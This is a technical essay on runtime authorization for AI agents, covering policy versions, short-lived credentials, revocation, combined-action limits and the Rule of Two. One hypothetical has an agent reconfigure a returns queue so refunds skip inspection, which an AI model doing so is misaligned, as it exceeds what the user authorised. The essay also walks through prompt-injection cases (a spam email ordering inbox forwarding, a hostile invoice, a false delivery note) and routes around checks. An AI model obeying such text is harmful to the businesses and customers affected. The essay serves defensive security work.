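| Re-evaluate under version 13 | The payment service refuses | New limits apply at once | A refusal can leave a task half finished |
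| Stop and ask | The refund waits for a person | Someone can consider why the rule changed | Delay, and more requests to review |

Honouring the old version is reasonable if the shop lowered the ceiling to save money. Morgan considered this refund under the rules then in force, and Dana may already have told the customer to expect $180. If every approval lasts 15 minutes, the delay is also limited, because no approval given under version 12 is valid after 10:20.

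The case for re-evaluation is stronger if the shop lowered the ceiling because it discovered a fraud. It would then want to stop every large refund, including approved ones, since the approvals might be part of the fraud. OpenAI recommends checking consequential actions against current policy while work is under way. But if the agent has already put the returned goods back into stock, refusing the refund leaves the customer with neither the goods nor the money.

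Stopping to ask makes sense when the software can't determine the purpose of a change, but it helps only if the person asked can make an exception. If Morgan can approve refunds below the ceiling but not above it, asking Morgan to approve a larger refund only delays the refusal. A change that affects hundreds of pending actions would also produce hundreds of requests at once.

The shop can handle each policy change differently. Whoever writes version 13 knows why the ceiling was lowered and can include a transition rule, such as letting approvals given before 10:05 stand until they expire. Without such a rule, re-evaluation is the safer default for payments, because the shop can still pay a refund it wrongly refused but may never recover one it wrongly paid.

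### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

To re-evaluate an action, software must know which rules and permissions are current. That is difficult when many servers hold copies of them. Google faced this problem with Zanzibar, the system that stores permissions for services such as Calendar, Drive and YouTube. Pang, Caceres and colleagues (2019), in *Zanzibar*, describe a "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has lost access can see new material because a server consults old permissions:

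1. Alice removes Bob from the list of people who can view a document.
2. Alice asks Charlie to add new content to it.
3. Bob opens the document. A server with an old copy of the list lets Bob read the new content.

The order of changes matters too. If Alice removes Bob's access to a folder and Charlie then moves documents into it, the documents inherit the folder's permissions. A server that registers Charlie's change but not Alice's would show Bob the documents.

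Always consulting the latest permissions would solve this, but Pang and colleagues rejected that for most checks because it would require slow communication between distant data centres and make the system less available. Instead, Zanzibar gives each change a timestamp that respects cause and effect. When Charlie saves the new content, the application stores a token with it, called a zookie, which encodes the time. Later checks must use permissions at least that recent:

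*T*(check) ≥ *T*(content) > *T*(removal)

Any server that shows the new content must therefore account for Bob's removal. Otherwise, it may use slightly old permissions, which keeps most checks fast. In a week of traffic from December 2018, checks with tokens more than ten seconds old outnumbered those with newer tokens by about 100 to one, and servers could usually answer the checks with older tokens from nearby data.

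Zanzibar is stricter about changes, checking each request to modify content against the latest permissions. Agents could do the same, using permissions a few seconds old to look up an order but the latest ones to issue a refund. Even in Zanzibar, a small gap remains between the check and the change, because the application doesn't have to save the content in the same transaction as the check.

Zanzibar also uses a single version of its configuration for each request, even if many servers help answer it. The shop needs the same consistency. Suppose version 13 lowers the ceiling to $150 and, because refunds are now smaller, drops the approval requirement. A server that combined version 12's ceiling with version 13's approval rule would pay a $180 refund without approval, which neither version allows.

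### Binding a decision to a version

Google designed Zanzibar for people's permissions, and its tokens record a time, not a policy version. Some recent proposals for agents attach the version to the decision itself. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and works as follows:

1. Faramesh rewrites the proposed action in a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in the order of their fields become identical, and computes a hash of the result.
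2. It evaluates the action against the policy and a snapshot of the system's state.
3. If the policy permits the action, Faramesh issues a signed artifact tied to the hash, the policy version and a digest of the state.
4. The tool runs the action only if it receives a valid artifact that matches.

The decision *d* depends on the action *A*, the policy *P* and the state *S*:

(*A*, *P*, *S*) ↦ *d*

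The same three inputs always give the same decision. In Fatmi's example, an agent asks to send an email, and Faramesh defers the request for approval. Replaying the request with the same inputs defers it again, but under a tighter policy Faramesh denies it.

At 10:09 the artifact for the $180 refund would specify version 12, and the tool would refuse it because version 13 is in force. The state digest would also detect a change in the facts, such as a new card on the customer's account. But the shop would have to choose carefully which facts to include in the snapshot. If it included every order, each purchase by any customer would change the snapshot and invalidate all the pending refunds.

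In tests, all 50,000 attempts to act under an outdated policy version failed. A complete decision took a median of 2.2 milliseconds, so a second check just before the action would add little delay. The evidence comes from one benchmark on a single computer, where it is easy to know which version is current. Fatmi also reports 99.93% coverage in normal operation, defined as the share of attempted executions left after subtracting those that ran without a valid artifact. Taken literally, this means seven in every 10,000 attempts ran without authorization, which is hard to reconcile with the other results, in which every listed attempt to bypass the check failed. Fatmi attributes the shortfall to deliberately injected faults and malformed requests.

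Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, bind the version earlier, when the user makes a request. A server turns the request into an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of the kinds of action, resources and effects that the request justifies. A certificate *C* is valid at time *t* when:

Valid(*C*, *u*, *t*) = (*h* = *H*(*u*)) ∧ BindOK(*b*) ∧ VersionOK(*v*) ∧ (*t* < *τ*) ∧ ¬Revoked(*C*)

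The stored hash *h* must match the user's request *u*, and the certificate must belong to this user, application and session (*b*). The policy and tool versions *v* must be current, the expiry time *τ* must be in the future, and the certificate must not have been revoked. An outdated certificate leads to a denial or a request for clarification. Certificates can also expire after a set number of conversational turns, or once the agent completes the action.

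The design includes the version check, but the prototype does not implement it. In 306 trials with real models, no unsafe action ran to completion. But in 9% to 27% of the tasks that involved an attack or a mismatched call, the system accepted a draft action that went beyond the user's request. Zhu and Wang count these drafts as failures because they are a form of persistent authority. A reviewer could release a draft refund days later, after the certificate behind it had expired, so the payment service should check the draft again when it is released.

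### Tools that change while the policy stays the same

The policy can stay at version 12 while the actions it permits increase. OpenAI gives the example of a connector (a link to an outside service) that can only read data until an update adds a write action. Suppose version 12 lets the shop's agent use every tool in the carrier's connector, which at first contains only `get_status`. If the carrier then adds `redirect_parcel`, the agent can send customers' parcels to other addresses, although nobody at the shop has changed a rule and the log would still show version 12.

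OpenAI recommends keeping new actions unavailable until the connector's owner has reviewed them. A policy that allows only individually listed tools does this automatically. Zhu and Wang's certificates also cover the version of the tool registry, which is the server's list of tools and their properties, so updating the registry would invalidate the certificates already issued.

These measures detect changes to a tool's definition, but not changes to its behavior that leave the definition the same. For example, `get_status` could begin marking a parcel as collected whenever someone looked it up, without any change to its name or schema. When a tool runs on another company's server, the shop can test it regularly and restrict what its credential can change, but it otherwise depends on the provider to announce such changes.

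### How long authority lasts

Authority can end in several ways, and a system can combine them.

| Form of authority | What ends it | Refund example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing credential | Someone revokes it | A permanent key for `support-bot` | A thief can use it until somebody notices |
| Short-lived token | The expiry time | A refund token that lasts 15 minutes | The holder can use it many times before it expires |
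| Single-use grant | The first use | Permission for one refund of order 4417 | If the reply gets lost, the agent can't tell whether it has used the grant |
| Task-bound authority | The end of the task | Refund access until Dana's request is closed | Software must recognise when the task has ended |

A single-use grant works only if two simultaneous requests can't both use it. Fatmi sent Faramesh a million copies of one request through 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice. Faramesh detects copies by the action's hash, so, as described, it could treat a legitimate second refund with the same details as a copy. A unique number in each request would prevent this.

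He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, combine a time limit with authority for one specific change. The agent proposes an outcome, and a policy engine compares the proposal with the current state of the system. An approved proposal becomes an execution contract:

*C* = (*a*, *R*, *T*)

The contract permits action *a* on resource *R* for the period *T*. To enforce it, OpenKedge creates a temporary Amazon Web Services credential with the same limits. A credential for shutting down one server can't affect another, even if an attacker takes control of the agent right after approval.

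In He and Yu's tests on simulated cloud infrastructure, the system refused to delete a server that other systems depended on and to shrink a cluster during heavy traffic. These tests cover the decision, but not changes in the facts while the credential remains valid. A server that nobody needs at 10:02 may be in use by 10:09, and the contract would still permit its deletion. A shorter *T* reduces this risk, and checking again just before the deletion would reduce it further. Policy checks averaged 11 milliseconds, so a second one would usually add little delay.

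An action that waits for a decision also widens the gap. Errico's specification requires a time limit on deferred actions, after which the system denies them by default. The system must also record the user's identity and role when the agent submits the action, and preserve them while it waits. That is useful for the record, but Dana could lose permission to issue refunds in the meantime. Errico separately requires checks that identity information is fresh and unrevoked, and repeating those checks when the action resumes would be safest.

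### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations. Stopping it ends a running program, while revoking its authority makes other systems reject its credentials. Suppose an employee notices at 10:08 that the shop's agent is issuing suspicious refunds.

If the employee only stops the agent, its payment token remains valid until 10:17, and a sub-agent or thief with a copy could keep issuing refunds. If the employee only revokes the token, a refund already in the payment service's queue may still go through. The agent would also keep running and could use its other credentials to send emails or change orders.

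Revocation can also take time to work. Some services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. Blocking new tokens doesn't affect those already issued. OpenAI advises security teams to revoke the narrowest authority involved and then verify that they have contained any work the agent passed to other systems.

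### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025 attackers exploited the standing access of Drift, a chat agent that companies place on their websites. Its owner, the sales software company Salesloft, let customers connect Drift to their Salesforce accounts. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers stole the OAuth tokens for these connections and used them between 8 and 18 August to export large amounts of customer data. Google estimated that the theft potentially affected more than 700 organisations. The attackers searched the data for passwords and other credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud services. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

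The attack did not depend on prompt injection or on a mistake by a language model. Drift needed access to Salesforce when it handled a visitor's enquiry, but its tokens worked at any time and for anyone who held them. If Drift's authority had ended with each conversation, the thieves would have had much less to use. Shortening the lifetime of access tokens alone offers little protection against a thief who also has a refresh token, because the thief can use it to get new access tokens.

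Revoking the tokens ended the attackers' access through Drift, but it could not recover the exported data or disable the passwords in it. The affected companies had to replace those passwords separately.

### Tasks that last hours or days

Short lifetimes are easy to manage for a refund that takes seconds. They are harder when the agent must wait two days for the warehouse to inspect a parcel. If the agent kept a valid 15-minute token throughout, it would need 191 renewals. With an independent 0.1% chance of failure at each renewal, the chance of at least one interruption would be:

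1 − 0.999¹⁹¹ ≈ 17%

With eight-hour tokens, the agent would need only five renewals, and the chance would be about 0.5%. Retrying a failed renewal would help in both cases, but the agent would still depend on the server that issues tokens. Pang and colleagues made high availability a goal for Zanzibar because services must deny access when they can't get an answer. Faramesh denied or deferred all 200 actions in tests that simulated timeouts and emergency shutdowns. Refusing actions in these cases is safe, but it also stops legitimate work.

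It is better to let the task last longer than the token. Dana's request can stay open for two days while a credential broker (a program that stores long-lived secrets and issues temporary tokens) provides a 15-minute token only when a step needs one. Before issuing each token, the broker can check that the task is still open, that Dana still has permission, and that the current policy allows the step. The agent needs no refund token while it waits for the warehouse. If the policy changes, a token issued under the old version lasts at most another 15 minutes.

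The broker also keeps long-lived secrets away from the agent, which might disclose them if it read hostile text. But the broker itself becomes a valuable target, as Salesloft's collection of customer tokens was.

Renewing an approval takes a person's time, unlike renewing a token, which takes a few milliseconds. The shop should therefore ask Morgan after the inspection, when it knows the amount, instead of asking at the start and repeating the request every 15 minutes. Zhu and Wang divide long tasks similarly. If a user asks an agent to find duplicate records and delete one, the first certificate allows only the search. The server issues another for the deletion after the user chooses a record.

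### Reconstructing a decision

Suppose the shop re-evaluates the refund at 10:09 and refuses it, and the customer complains months later. To explain the refusal, the shop needs a record of the information its software had at 10:09.

| Part of the record | Content for the 10:09 request |
|---|---|
| Action | `issue_refund`, order 4417, $180, the customer's original card |
| Identity | Dana, `support-bot`, the agent session, and their permissions at the time |
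| Policy | Version 13, the $150 ceiling |
| Approval | Morgan, at 10:02 under version 12, expiring at 10:17 |
| State | A digest of the order and payment records |
| Decision | Refused at 10:09 because the amount exceeds the ceiling |
| Outcome | No payment |
| Integrity | A signature, and the hash of the previous record |

Errico's receipts include most of these fields, but not the policy version or the state digest. The specification requires another receipt when someone resolves a deferred action. Fatmi's sample record includes the policy version and the state digest, but omits the approver and the outcome.

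The shop can use a digest to confirm that its saved copy of an order is genuine, but it can't recreate the order from the digest. To repeat a decision, it must also keep the old policies, tool definitions and relevant data. Zanzibar stores earlier versions of permissions and can evaluate a check as of a past moment, until a clean-up process deletes those versions. Repeating a decision also requires rules that give the same result for the same inputs. If a language model scored how far the agent had drifted from its task, the shop should save the score, because the model might give a different one next time.

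A chain of hashes can reveal later changes to the log. Each record *r*ₙ has a hash that also covers the previous one:

*h*ₙ = *H*(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone changes "refused" to "allowed", the record's hash no longer matches the value stored in the next record. But someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, or delete the newest records. The shop can guard against this by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party.

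Errico requires a signature that anyone with the public key can verify offline, which helps outsiders check individual records. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a draft that expires in March 2027, proposes a portable format for such records. It argues that ordinary central logs require trust in their operator, who could alter or omit entries without anyone noticing. A signature proves that a receipt has not changed since the issuer signed it, but not that its contents were true. Separate receipts also cannot show that one is missing, which is a reason to link them in a chain as well.

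Detailed records also create a privacy risk. Errico's receipts include the session's accumulated context, which could contain customers' messages. OpenAI recommends minimising or redacting sensitive content, and Zhu and Wang suggest storing hashes instead of the user's text. A plain hash does little to protect a predictable value. For example, there are only 20,000 possible refund amounts up to $200, so anyone with the log could hash them all and find the match. A keyed hash, which requires a secret to compute, prevents this.

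If a customer asks the shop to delete their data, removing it from the chained records would break the chain. The shop can instead store personal details separately and put only their keyed hashes in the chain. It can then delete the details without affecting the other records, but investigators lose the text that might have explained the agent's request. As a compromise, the shop could keep the full context for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and the basic facts of the decision for longer.

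## Permitted actions that do harm together

The six questions about an action each apply to a single tool call, but many of an organisation's limits apply to several calls together. These include limits on how much money may leave in a day, who may receive customers' data, and which steps a return must go through. An agent can therefore make a series of calls that all pass their checks and still produce a result that nobody authorised. OpenAI tells security teams to test for this failure, in which "approved capabilities combine into an unintended business effect".

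| Pattern | What each check sees | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | One approved refund of $180, below the $200 ceiling | Nine refunds, or $1,620, against an intended daily limit of $1,000 |
| Disclosure | A permitted read of customer data, then a permitted email to a partner | Customers' data leaves the company |
| Change of process | One valid edit to a record or setting | Refunds go out without the inspection the shop requires |

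### Nine refunds in a day

Suppose the shop's finance manager wants the agent to refund no more than $1,000 a day. The agent issues nine $180 refunds in one day, each for a different order. Three supervisors approve three each, so none of them sees more than $540. The total is $620 over the limit, even though every call has the right tool, card, requester, policy version and approval, and every approval is still valid.

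Version 12 of the refund policy contains only a ceiling for each refund and an approval threshold. Software can't enforce a daily limit that exists only in the manager's head, so the shop must first add it to the policy. The payment service can then keep a running total and allow a refund *r* only when:

*r* + (refunds already paid in the period) ≤ $1,000

Five refunds bring the total to $900, and the service refuses the sixth. The rule is simple, but the shop could easily implement it badly:

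- If two requests arrive when the total is $720, each may find room for another $180, and together they bring the total to $1,080. The service has to check and update the total in one step.
- If the total resets at midnight, the agent could refund $900 just before and $900 just after. A rolling 24-hour period prevents this.
- If each session has its own total, nine refunds in nine sessions never reach the limit. The total has to cover every session and agent that the limit is meant to restrict.

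The same method works for other things that software can count, such as deleted files, sent messages or computing costs. OpenAI recommends enforceable limits on execution because repeated actions can disrupt services or spread an error, even when each action is harmless by itself.

### A read followed by a message

Disclosure is harder to control because it combines two different kinds of call. An employee may be entitled to read customer records and to email partners, but not to email customer records to partners. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, calls this kind of combination "tool chain abuse". Tallam argues that conventional policy engines miss it because they are stateless, so they evaluate each request without a record of earlier ones.

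Surapani and colleagues recommend checking actions both at a gateway at the email service and inside the harness. They point out that the gateway can detect a valid token and an outside recipient, but not what the agent read beforehand, so it must either block all external email or let this message through. A check inside the harness has access to the earlier read, but some calls may bypass it.

One remedy is to track the sensitivity of the data an agent has read. In a sample rule from Errico, software denies an action *a* in session context *C* when:

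tool(*a*) = email ∧ recipient(*a*) ∉ internal domains ∧ personal data ∈ labels(*C*)

The labels can come from the data source, from pattern matching (for example, to find phone numbers), or from rules that assign a sensitivity level to each tool. Errico requires software to treat data as highly sensitive if none of these methods can classify it.

The rule ignores the email's content, which is useful because a language model can summarise or reword what it has read, and Errico considers tracking data through such changes an unsolved problem. But the rule would stop the shop's agent from replying to a customer after looking up that customer's order. The shop would need an exception for messages that contain only the recipient's data, and software would have to inspect the content to apply it.

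### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two well-known rules of thumb address dangerous combinations when developers choose an agent's tools, before it makes any calls. In June 2025 Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining three things:

- "access to your private data"
- "exposure to untrusted content", which means any way for text or images controlled by an attacker to reach the model
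- "the ability to externally communicate" in a way that someone could use to steal the data

An agent with all three can read hostile text, follow its instructions to collect private data, and send that data to the attacker. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid the trifecta, because no filter catches every attack.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, builds on Willison's idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

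- **A:** it can "process untrustworthy inputs"
- **B:** it can "have access to sensitive systems or private data"
- **C:** it can "change state or communicate externally"

If a task needs all three, Meta requires supervision by a person who approves actions or by another reliable form of validation. The rule covers more than data theft, since B includes sensitive systems and C includes changing things. An agent that reads web pages and can delete a production database has all three properties even if it can't send a message.

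Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message with instructions to forward the user's inbox. The developer could let the assistant read only messages from trusted senders (removing A), run it without real private data (removing B), or require approval for messages to new recipients (restricting C). An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently losing the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

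In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (posting as simonw, 2025) objected that Meta's diagram marked untrusted input combined with the ability to change state as safe. That combination can cause harm even without private data. Willison conceded that an exception for it would spoil the rule's simplicity.

### An agent that makes a mistake

Neither rule is designed for an agent that causes harm without reading hostile text. Suppose the shop's agent can read only records written by the shop's staff. Dana asks it to email the carrier a list of the week's returned parcels. The agent exports the wrong table and sends the carrier every customer's name, phone number and order history.

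| Condition | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Untrusted content (trifecta), or property A | No |
| Private data (trifecta), or property B | Yes |
| External communication (trifecta), or property C | Yes |

The agent lacks one part of the trifecta, and the Rule of Two allows it to work unsupervised, but the data still leaves the company. Meta's examples include a coding agent with properties B and C that changes production systems with little human intervention. An agent with similar powers could make the kind of mistake that deleted a developer's working files in September 2026.

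Neither rule is meant to cover this. Willison writes about attackers who steal data. Meta says its rule doesn't cover "agent mistakes" or excessive privileges, and that it supplements the principle of least privilege. An agent that satisfies either rule is less exposed to prompt injection, but it may still need limits on what it can do by accident.

Errico's sample rule would have stopped Dana's email, because the rule depends on what the agent had read and where the message was going, regardless of what caused the agent to send it. The rule would have allowed the correct email if the agent had read only parcel numbers and return dates.

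### Judging a call by the session's history

In Errico's specification, AARM, the session context is a running record of the request and everything the agent has done since. The sample rule uses this record, and AARM also uses it to sort actions into four classes.

| Class | Errico's case | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | An agent tries to delete the production database | Deny, whatever the context |
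| Context-dependent deny | An agent reads customers' personal data and then emails an outside recipient | Deny, although policy permits each action |
| Context-dependent allow | An agent tries to delete records, and the user had asked it to "clean up my test data" | Allow, or ask a person, although the default is to deny |
| Context-dependent defer | An agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, after an ambiguous request | Suspend until more information is available |

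The software blocks forbidden actions without considering the context, so a message claiming that the chief executive urgently needs the database deleted has no effect. The software defers an action when a rule depends on information the session doesn't yet contain, when two rules of equal priority conflict, or when an optional confidence score is too low. Any later action that depends on a deferred one must also wait.

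Detecting these classes takes more information than a tool call normally carries. A gateway between the agent and its tools can inspect the calls and their results, but it can't compare them with the user's request unless the harness passes the request along. Software that monitors an agent at the operating-system level has even less information about what the agent's actions mean, and Errico doesn't consider it sufficient alone.

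A session's history also ends with the session. If an agent saves customer data to a file today and another session emails the file tomorrow, the second session's history doesn't show where the file came from. The same problem arises when one agent reads the data and another sends it. The label therefore has to stay with the file, just as the refund total has to stay with the payment service.

### ToolGuardian's composite workflows

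*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, July 2026) tests how much rules about combinations of actions contribute. It uses 20 scenarios in which software must allow or block an agent's actions. Twelve involve a single call, and eight are workflows with several steps.

In one composite workflow, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a site where developers share code and manage projects. Both tools are harmless and the task permits both actions, but together they could move sensitive records to an outside service. ToolGuardian blocks a workflow *W* when:

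∃ *i* < *j* : sensitive read(*i*) ∧ external update(*j*) ∧ no exception for *W*

In words, step *i* reads sensitive data, a later step *j* updates an outside service, and nobody has approved that flow in advance. The order matters because an update made before the read can't contain the data. Like Errico's rule, this one doesn't check whether the update includes any of the data.

The researchers implemented their policy as a set of logical rules, an ordinary program, and instructions to a language model. All three versions classified all 20 scenarios correctly. The researchers then removed parts of the ordinary program.

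| Version of the program | Single calls judged correctly | Composite workflows judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12 of 12 | 8 of 8 |
| Without rules about combinations | 12 of 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Simplified further | 10 of 12 | 2 of 8 |

Without the rules about combinations, the program scored perfectly on single calls but allowed four workflows that it should have blocked. A security team that tested only single calls would have missed these failures.

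The experiment is weaker evidence that such rules would work in practice. Ravindran and Deochake designed the scenarios together with the rules, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that the software follows its specification. A program can't detect a bad combination of permitted steps without a rule about combinations, so some loss was inevitable. The workflows were short, and they note that real agents may take many more steps, with intermediate files and delayed effects.

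### Information that nobody can add up

Surapani and colleagues set out seven requirements for authorizing agents' actions and rated ten families of security mechanism against each. They call limits on aggregation "the least satisfied requirement". Eight families don't cover it at all, and the other two, which track how information flows and where it came from, cover it partially. At least one family substantially or completely covers each of the other six requirements.

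This finding is about information. A payment service can add up refunds, but there is no comparable total for what an agent has learned. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that combines a calendar, location data, emails and contacts to infer a relationship that none of those sources reveals alone. The shop's agent might combine delivery times and addresses to work out when a customer's home is usually empty. The harm can begin before the agent sends anything, because the inference itself may go beyond what the task requires.

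Database researchers have long known a simpler version of this problem, in which someone asks several harmless statistical questions and combines the answers to identify a person. Their defences include auditing queries and adding random noise to the results. Surapani and colleagues argue that these methods don't transfer directly to agents, which combine many kinds of data through ordinary language.

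A limit on the number of records an agent may read would help, but ten records about one person can reveal more than a thousand parcel numbers do. The survey found no mechanism that limits the total use of information according to the original task. Its ratings cover 89 sources, so they don't prove that no such mechanism exists. Such a limit would also conflict with usefulness, since people often use an agent because it can draw conclusions from several sources.

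### Edits that change the process

Suppose Dana asks the agent to clear a backlog of returns. The shop normally pays a refund only after the warehouse has inspected the parcel. The agent has permission to edit order tags, queue settings and message templates, and it makes three changes:

1. It tags the waiting orders as "low risk".
2. It changes the queue settings so that low-risk orders skip inspection.
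3. It edits the customer message to promise a refund as soon as the parcel arrives.

Each edit is valid, no data leaves the company, and every later refund may be within its limits. But Dana asked only for faster processing, and the shop now pays for returns that nobody has inspected. The new settings will continue to affect returns after the agent's session has ended.

Tallam calls this "workflow integrity loss", in which an agent's changes turn the process someone authorised into a different one. Tallam considers it the threat that most distinguishes agents from older data-security problems, which mainly concern information crossing a boundary. The proposed architecture has one "reasoning plane" that makes decisions and four planes that enforce them, covering the network, identity, the computer where the agent runs, and data. For workflow integrity, it relies on three measures:

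- evaluating the combined effect of the agent's plan before any action runs
- checking each change before it takes effect
- undoing changes that turn out to have altered the process

Evaluating the plan would help if the agent disclosed all three edits at the start, but agents often revise their plans as they work. Undoing the edits would restore the inspection step but would not recover refunds already paid. Tallam's software tests covered delegated permissions, record-keeping and speed but did not include a full trial with working agents, so the argument that the architecture prevents workflow integrity loss rests on its design.

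To protect this particular process more simply, the shop could have the payment service require a warehouse inspection scan before every refund, whatever the queue settings are. It could also require separate approval for changes to those settings. For both measures, someone must identify the essential steps in advance. The inspection is an obvious one, but many workflows depend on habits that nobody has written down.

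### Does history require a fallible judge?

Errico's specification treats the agent's model as untrustworthy, but also requires software to judge whether an action fits the user's intent. One objection is that this judgement needs another fallible model, which brings back the weakness that action-layer checks are meant to avoid.

Some uses of history avoid this objection. A running total is arithmetic, and a rule about the order of two labelled actions gives the same answer every time. These checks can still fail if a label is wrong or a rule is missing, but hostile text can't change how they work.

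It does apply to measures such as semantic distance, an optional part of AARM. Software uses a model to turn the original request *r*₀ and the current action *a*ₙ into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculates:

*d*(*r*₀, *a*ₙ) = 1 − cos(embed(*r*₀), embed(*a*ₙ))

A score near zero means that the two are similar. The score could help detect gradual drift. In Errico's example, a user asks for help preparing for a meeting with a client. The agent looks up the client, searches their emails, finds a mention of a competitor's prices, researches the competitor, and finally opens confidential strategy documents. Each step follows plausibly from the previous one, but the last is far from the request.

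The score is less useful when a small detail makes an action wrong. A refund to a stranger's card would probably score almost the same as the correct refund, because only the card number differs. Errico does not set a universal threshold and leaves open whether software can ever infer intent reliably, since some attacks may look identical to legitimate work.

Ravindran and Deochake's results suggest that a model is better at applying explicit rules than at coming up with its own. When they removed the detailed rules from their language model's instructions, its accuracy fell from 100% to 75%. The model blocked four legitimate scenarios and allowed one that it should have blocked. They tested one model on 20 scenarios, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

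A sensible compromise is to let a model's judgement make a decision stricter but never more lenient. If fixed rules allow an email but the model finds it suspicious, the email is held for a person to review. If the rules deny the email, the model can't override them. A mistaken or manipulated model could still block useful work or miss a harmful action, but it couldn't expand what the agent is allowed to do.

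Errico's "context-dependent allow" class breaks this rule when it permits a normally forbidden action without a person's confirmation. The example request, "clean up my test data," could be misjudged, as happened when Anthropic's automated reviewer handled a similar request to "clean up" a code change. Asking a person in these cases would be safer.

Even a model that can only add restrictions causes problems when it flags ordinary actions. If ten in every 10,000 actions overstepped, a model with the error rates from Anthropic's March tests would flag about eight of them, along with 40 ordinary ones. A person would have to examine six flagged actions, on average, to find one real problem, and might start approving them out of habit.

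## Whether questions about actions can replace the analysis of inputs

The case for putting the agent's actions first, ahead of the text and data that shape its behaviour, has four premises:

1. Nobody can guarantee that a model will never make a mistake or fall for hostile text.
2. Serious harm from an agent passes through its actions.
3. Software that the model doesn't control can stop every such action before it takes effect.
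4. That software can decide whether to allow the action using facts that hostile text can't alter.

A strong conclusion from these premises is that checks on actions can replace the analysis of inputs, including injection filters and the study of training data. A weaker conclusion is that organisations should add checks on actions and rely less on analysing inputs.

A simple formula shows what separates the two. The expected harm from an attack is roughly:

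*H* = *a* × *m* × *L* + *R*

Here *a* is the chance that the attack makes the model propose a harmful call, *m* is the chance that the check lets the call through, *L* is the average loss when it does, and *R* is the expected harm that involves no tool call. Filters and training lower *a* and may lower *R*. Checks on actions lower *m*. The strong conclusion requires *m* and *R* to be close to zero, because otherwise lowering *a* still prevents harm. The weaker conclusion requires only that checks on actions lower *m* substantially and reliably.

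### The case for the action boundary

Few people dispute the first premise for current models. Errico argues that a model can't serve as a security boundary because its output varies between runs, nobody can verify the reasoning behind it, and good behaviour in tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in production. Errico prefers the point where a tool call becomes an operation on another system, which has four useful properties:

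- **Observable:** a tool call is a structured request that software can inspect.
- **Controllable:** the call has to pass through a tool's interface to have an effect.
- **Stable:** developers may redesign their agents, but effects will still occur at this point.
- **Meaningful:** software can judge whether sending customers' data to an outside address breaks a rule, without judging the reasoning that led there.

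The claim about meaning is the weakest, because Errico also says that an action's meaning depends on the session around it, and an attacker may have written part of that session. Errico's specification doesn't support replacing the analysis of inputs with questions about actions either. It relies on tracking where inputs came from to defend against poisoned memories and tampered files, and it lets a policy use an injection detector's score.

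The O'Reilly essay that says "the injection isn't the breach; the action is" makes a similar case with a purchasing agent. Hostile text causes the agent to approve an invoice for $1.2 million. A fixed rule limits approvals to $50,000, so the software discards the action and notifies a person. Checking the amount against the limit has a definite answer and does not require the software to solve the open-ended problem of recognising every disguised instruction.

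An attacker who guessed the limits could submit a false invoice for $9,000 in an approved vendor's name, which is also below the essay's $10,000 threshold for human review. To catch this, the essay recommends comparing the amount with the company's own record of what it owes. The essay's conclusion is weaker than its slogan, because it calls input filtering necessary and advises teams to keep improving it once they have put rules around their most dangerous actions.

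### Harm without an unauthorised call

An agent can cause harm just by misinforming people. Suppose a hostile delivery note leads the shop's agent to tell Dana, falsely, that the warehouse has received the parcel for order 4417. Dana asks for the refund, Morgan approves it, and the answers to all six questions look correct. The refund is a harmful action, but the note brought it about by misleading the people who authorised it.

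The shop could prevent this by having the payment service check for the warehouse's own scan before paying. That works wherever an independent record exists, but it wouldn't help a manager who signs a contract after reading a distorted summary of it. *Trident* (2026) presents one of the most elaborate recent defences and lists misleading summaries among the attacks that defence doesn't stop. Nearly half of the attacks that got past ROPE did their damage in the agent's reply.

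Reading data can also be harmful. Software can check a read, but an agent often needs sensitive records to do its job, and OpenAI notes that a later approval doesn't undo the read.

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, argue for input screening on similar grounds. A check on tool calls runs only after the model has read the hostile text, which may already have influenced its plan and its reply. Their defence therefore has two layers. The first searches incoming text for suspicious patterns, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions, before the model reads it. The second allows each proposed tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and can use the first layer's findings to decide.

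The tests used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own machine, with working test accounts for email and chat and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. The benchmark contains 169 attacks with five goals, such as turning off the firewall or transferring cryptocurrency. Without the defence, the attack success rate ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With both layers of the defence running, the rate for GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 27.2% to zero. On a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted nine of 899 tool calls.

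This is weak evidence for the screening layer. The main result covers both layers together, so we can't tell how much screening contributed. All five goals also require the agent to use a tool, so the benchmark couldn't measure the best reason for screening, which is protection against misleading replies. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven rules for the specific resources under attack and warn against treating the result as general protection.

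### Routes around the check

The third premise depends on *complete mediation*, the principle that every access to a protected resource goes through a check. This is easiest for narrow tools such as `issue_refund`. A call to run a script is harder to check because its name and parameters reveal little about what the script will do.

The O'Reilly essay concedes that a rule can decide whether an agent may run code, but the code itself still needs containment. OpenAI similarly warns that an agent with a command line and unrestricted network access can get around higher-level controls. Other effects bypass the check because they aren't ordinary tool calls, like the image request in ForcedLeak, or because they come from the harness's built-in tools that don't use the gateway.

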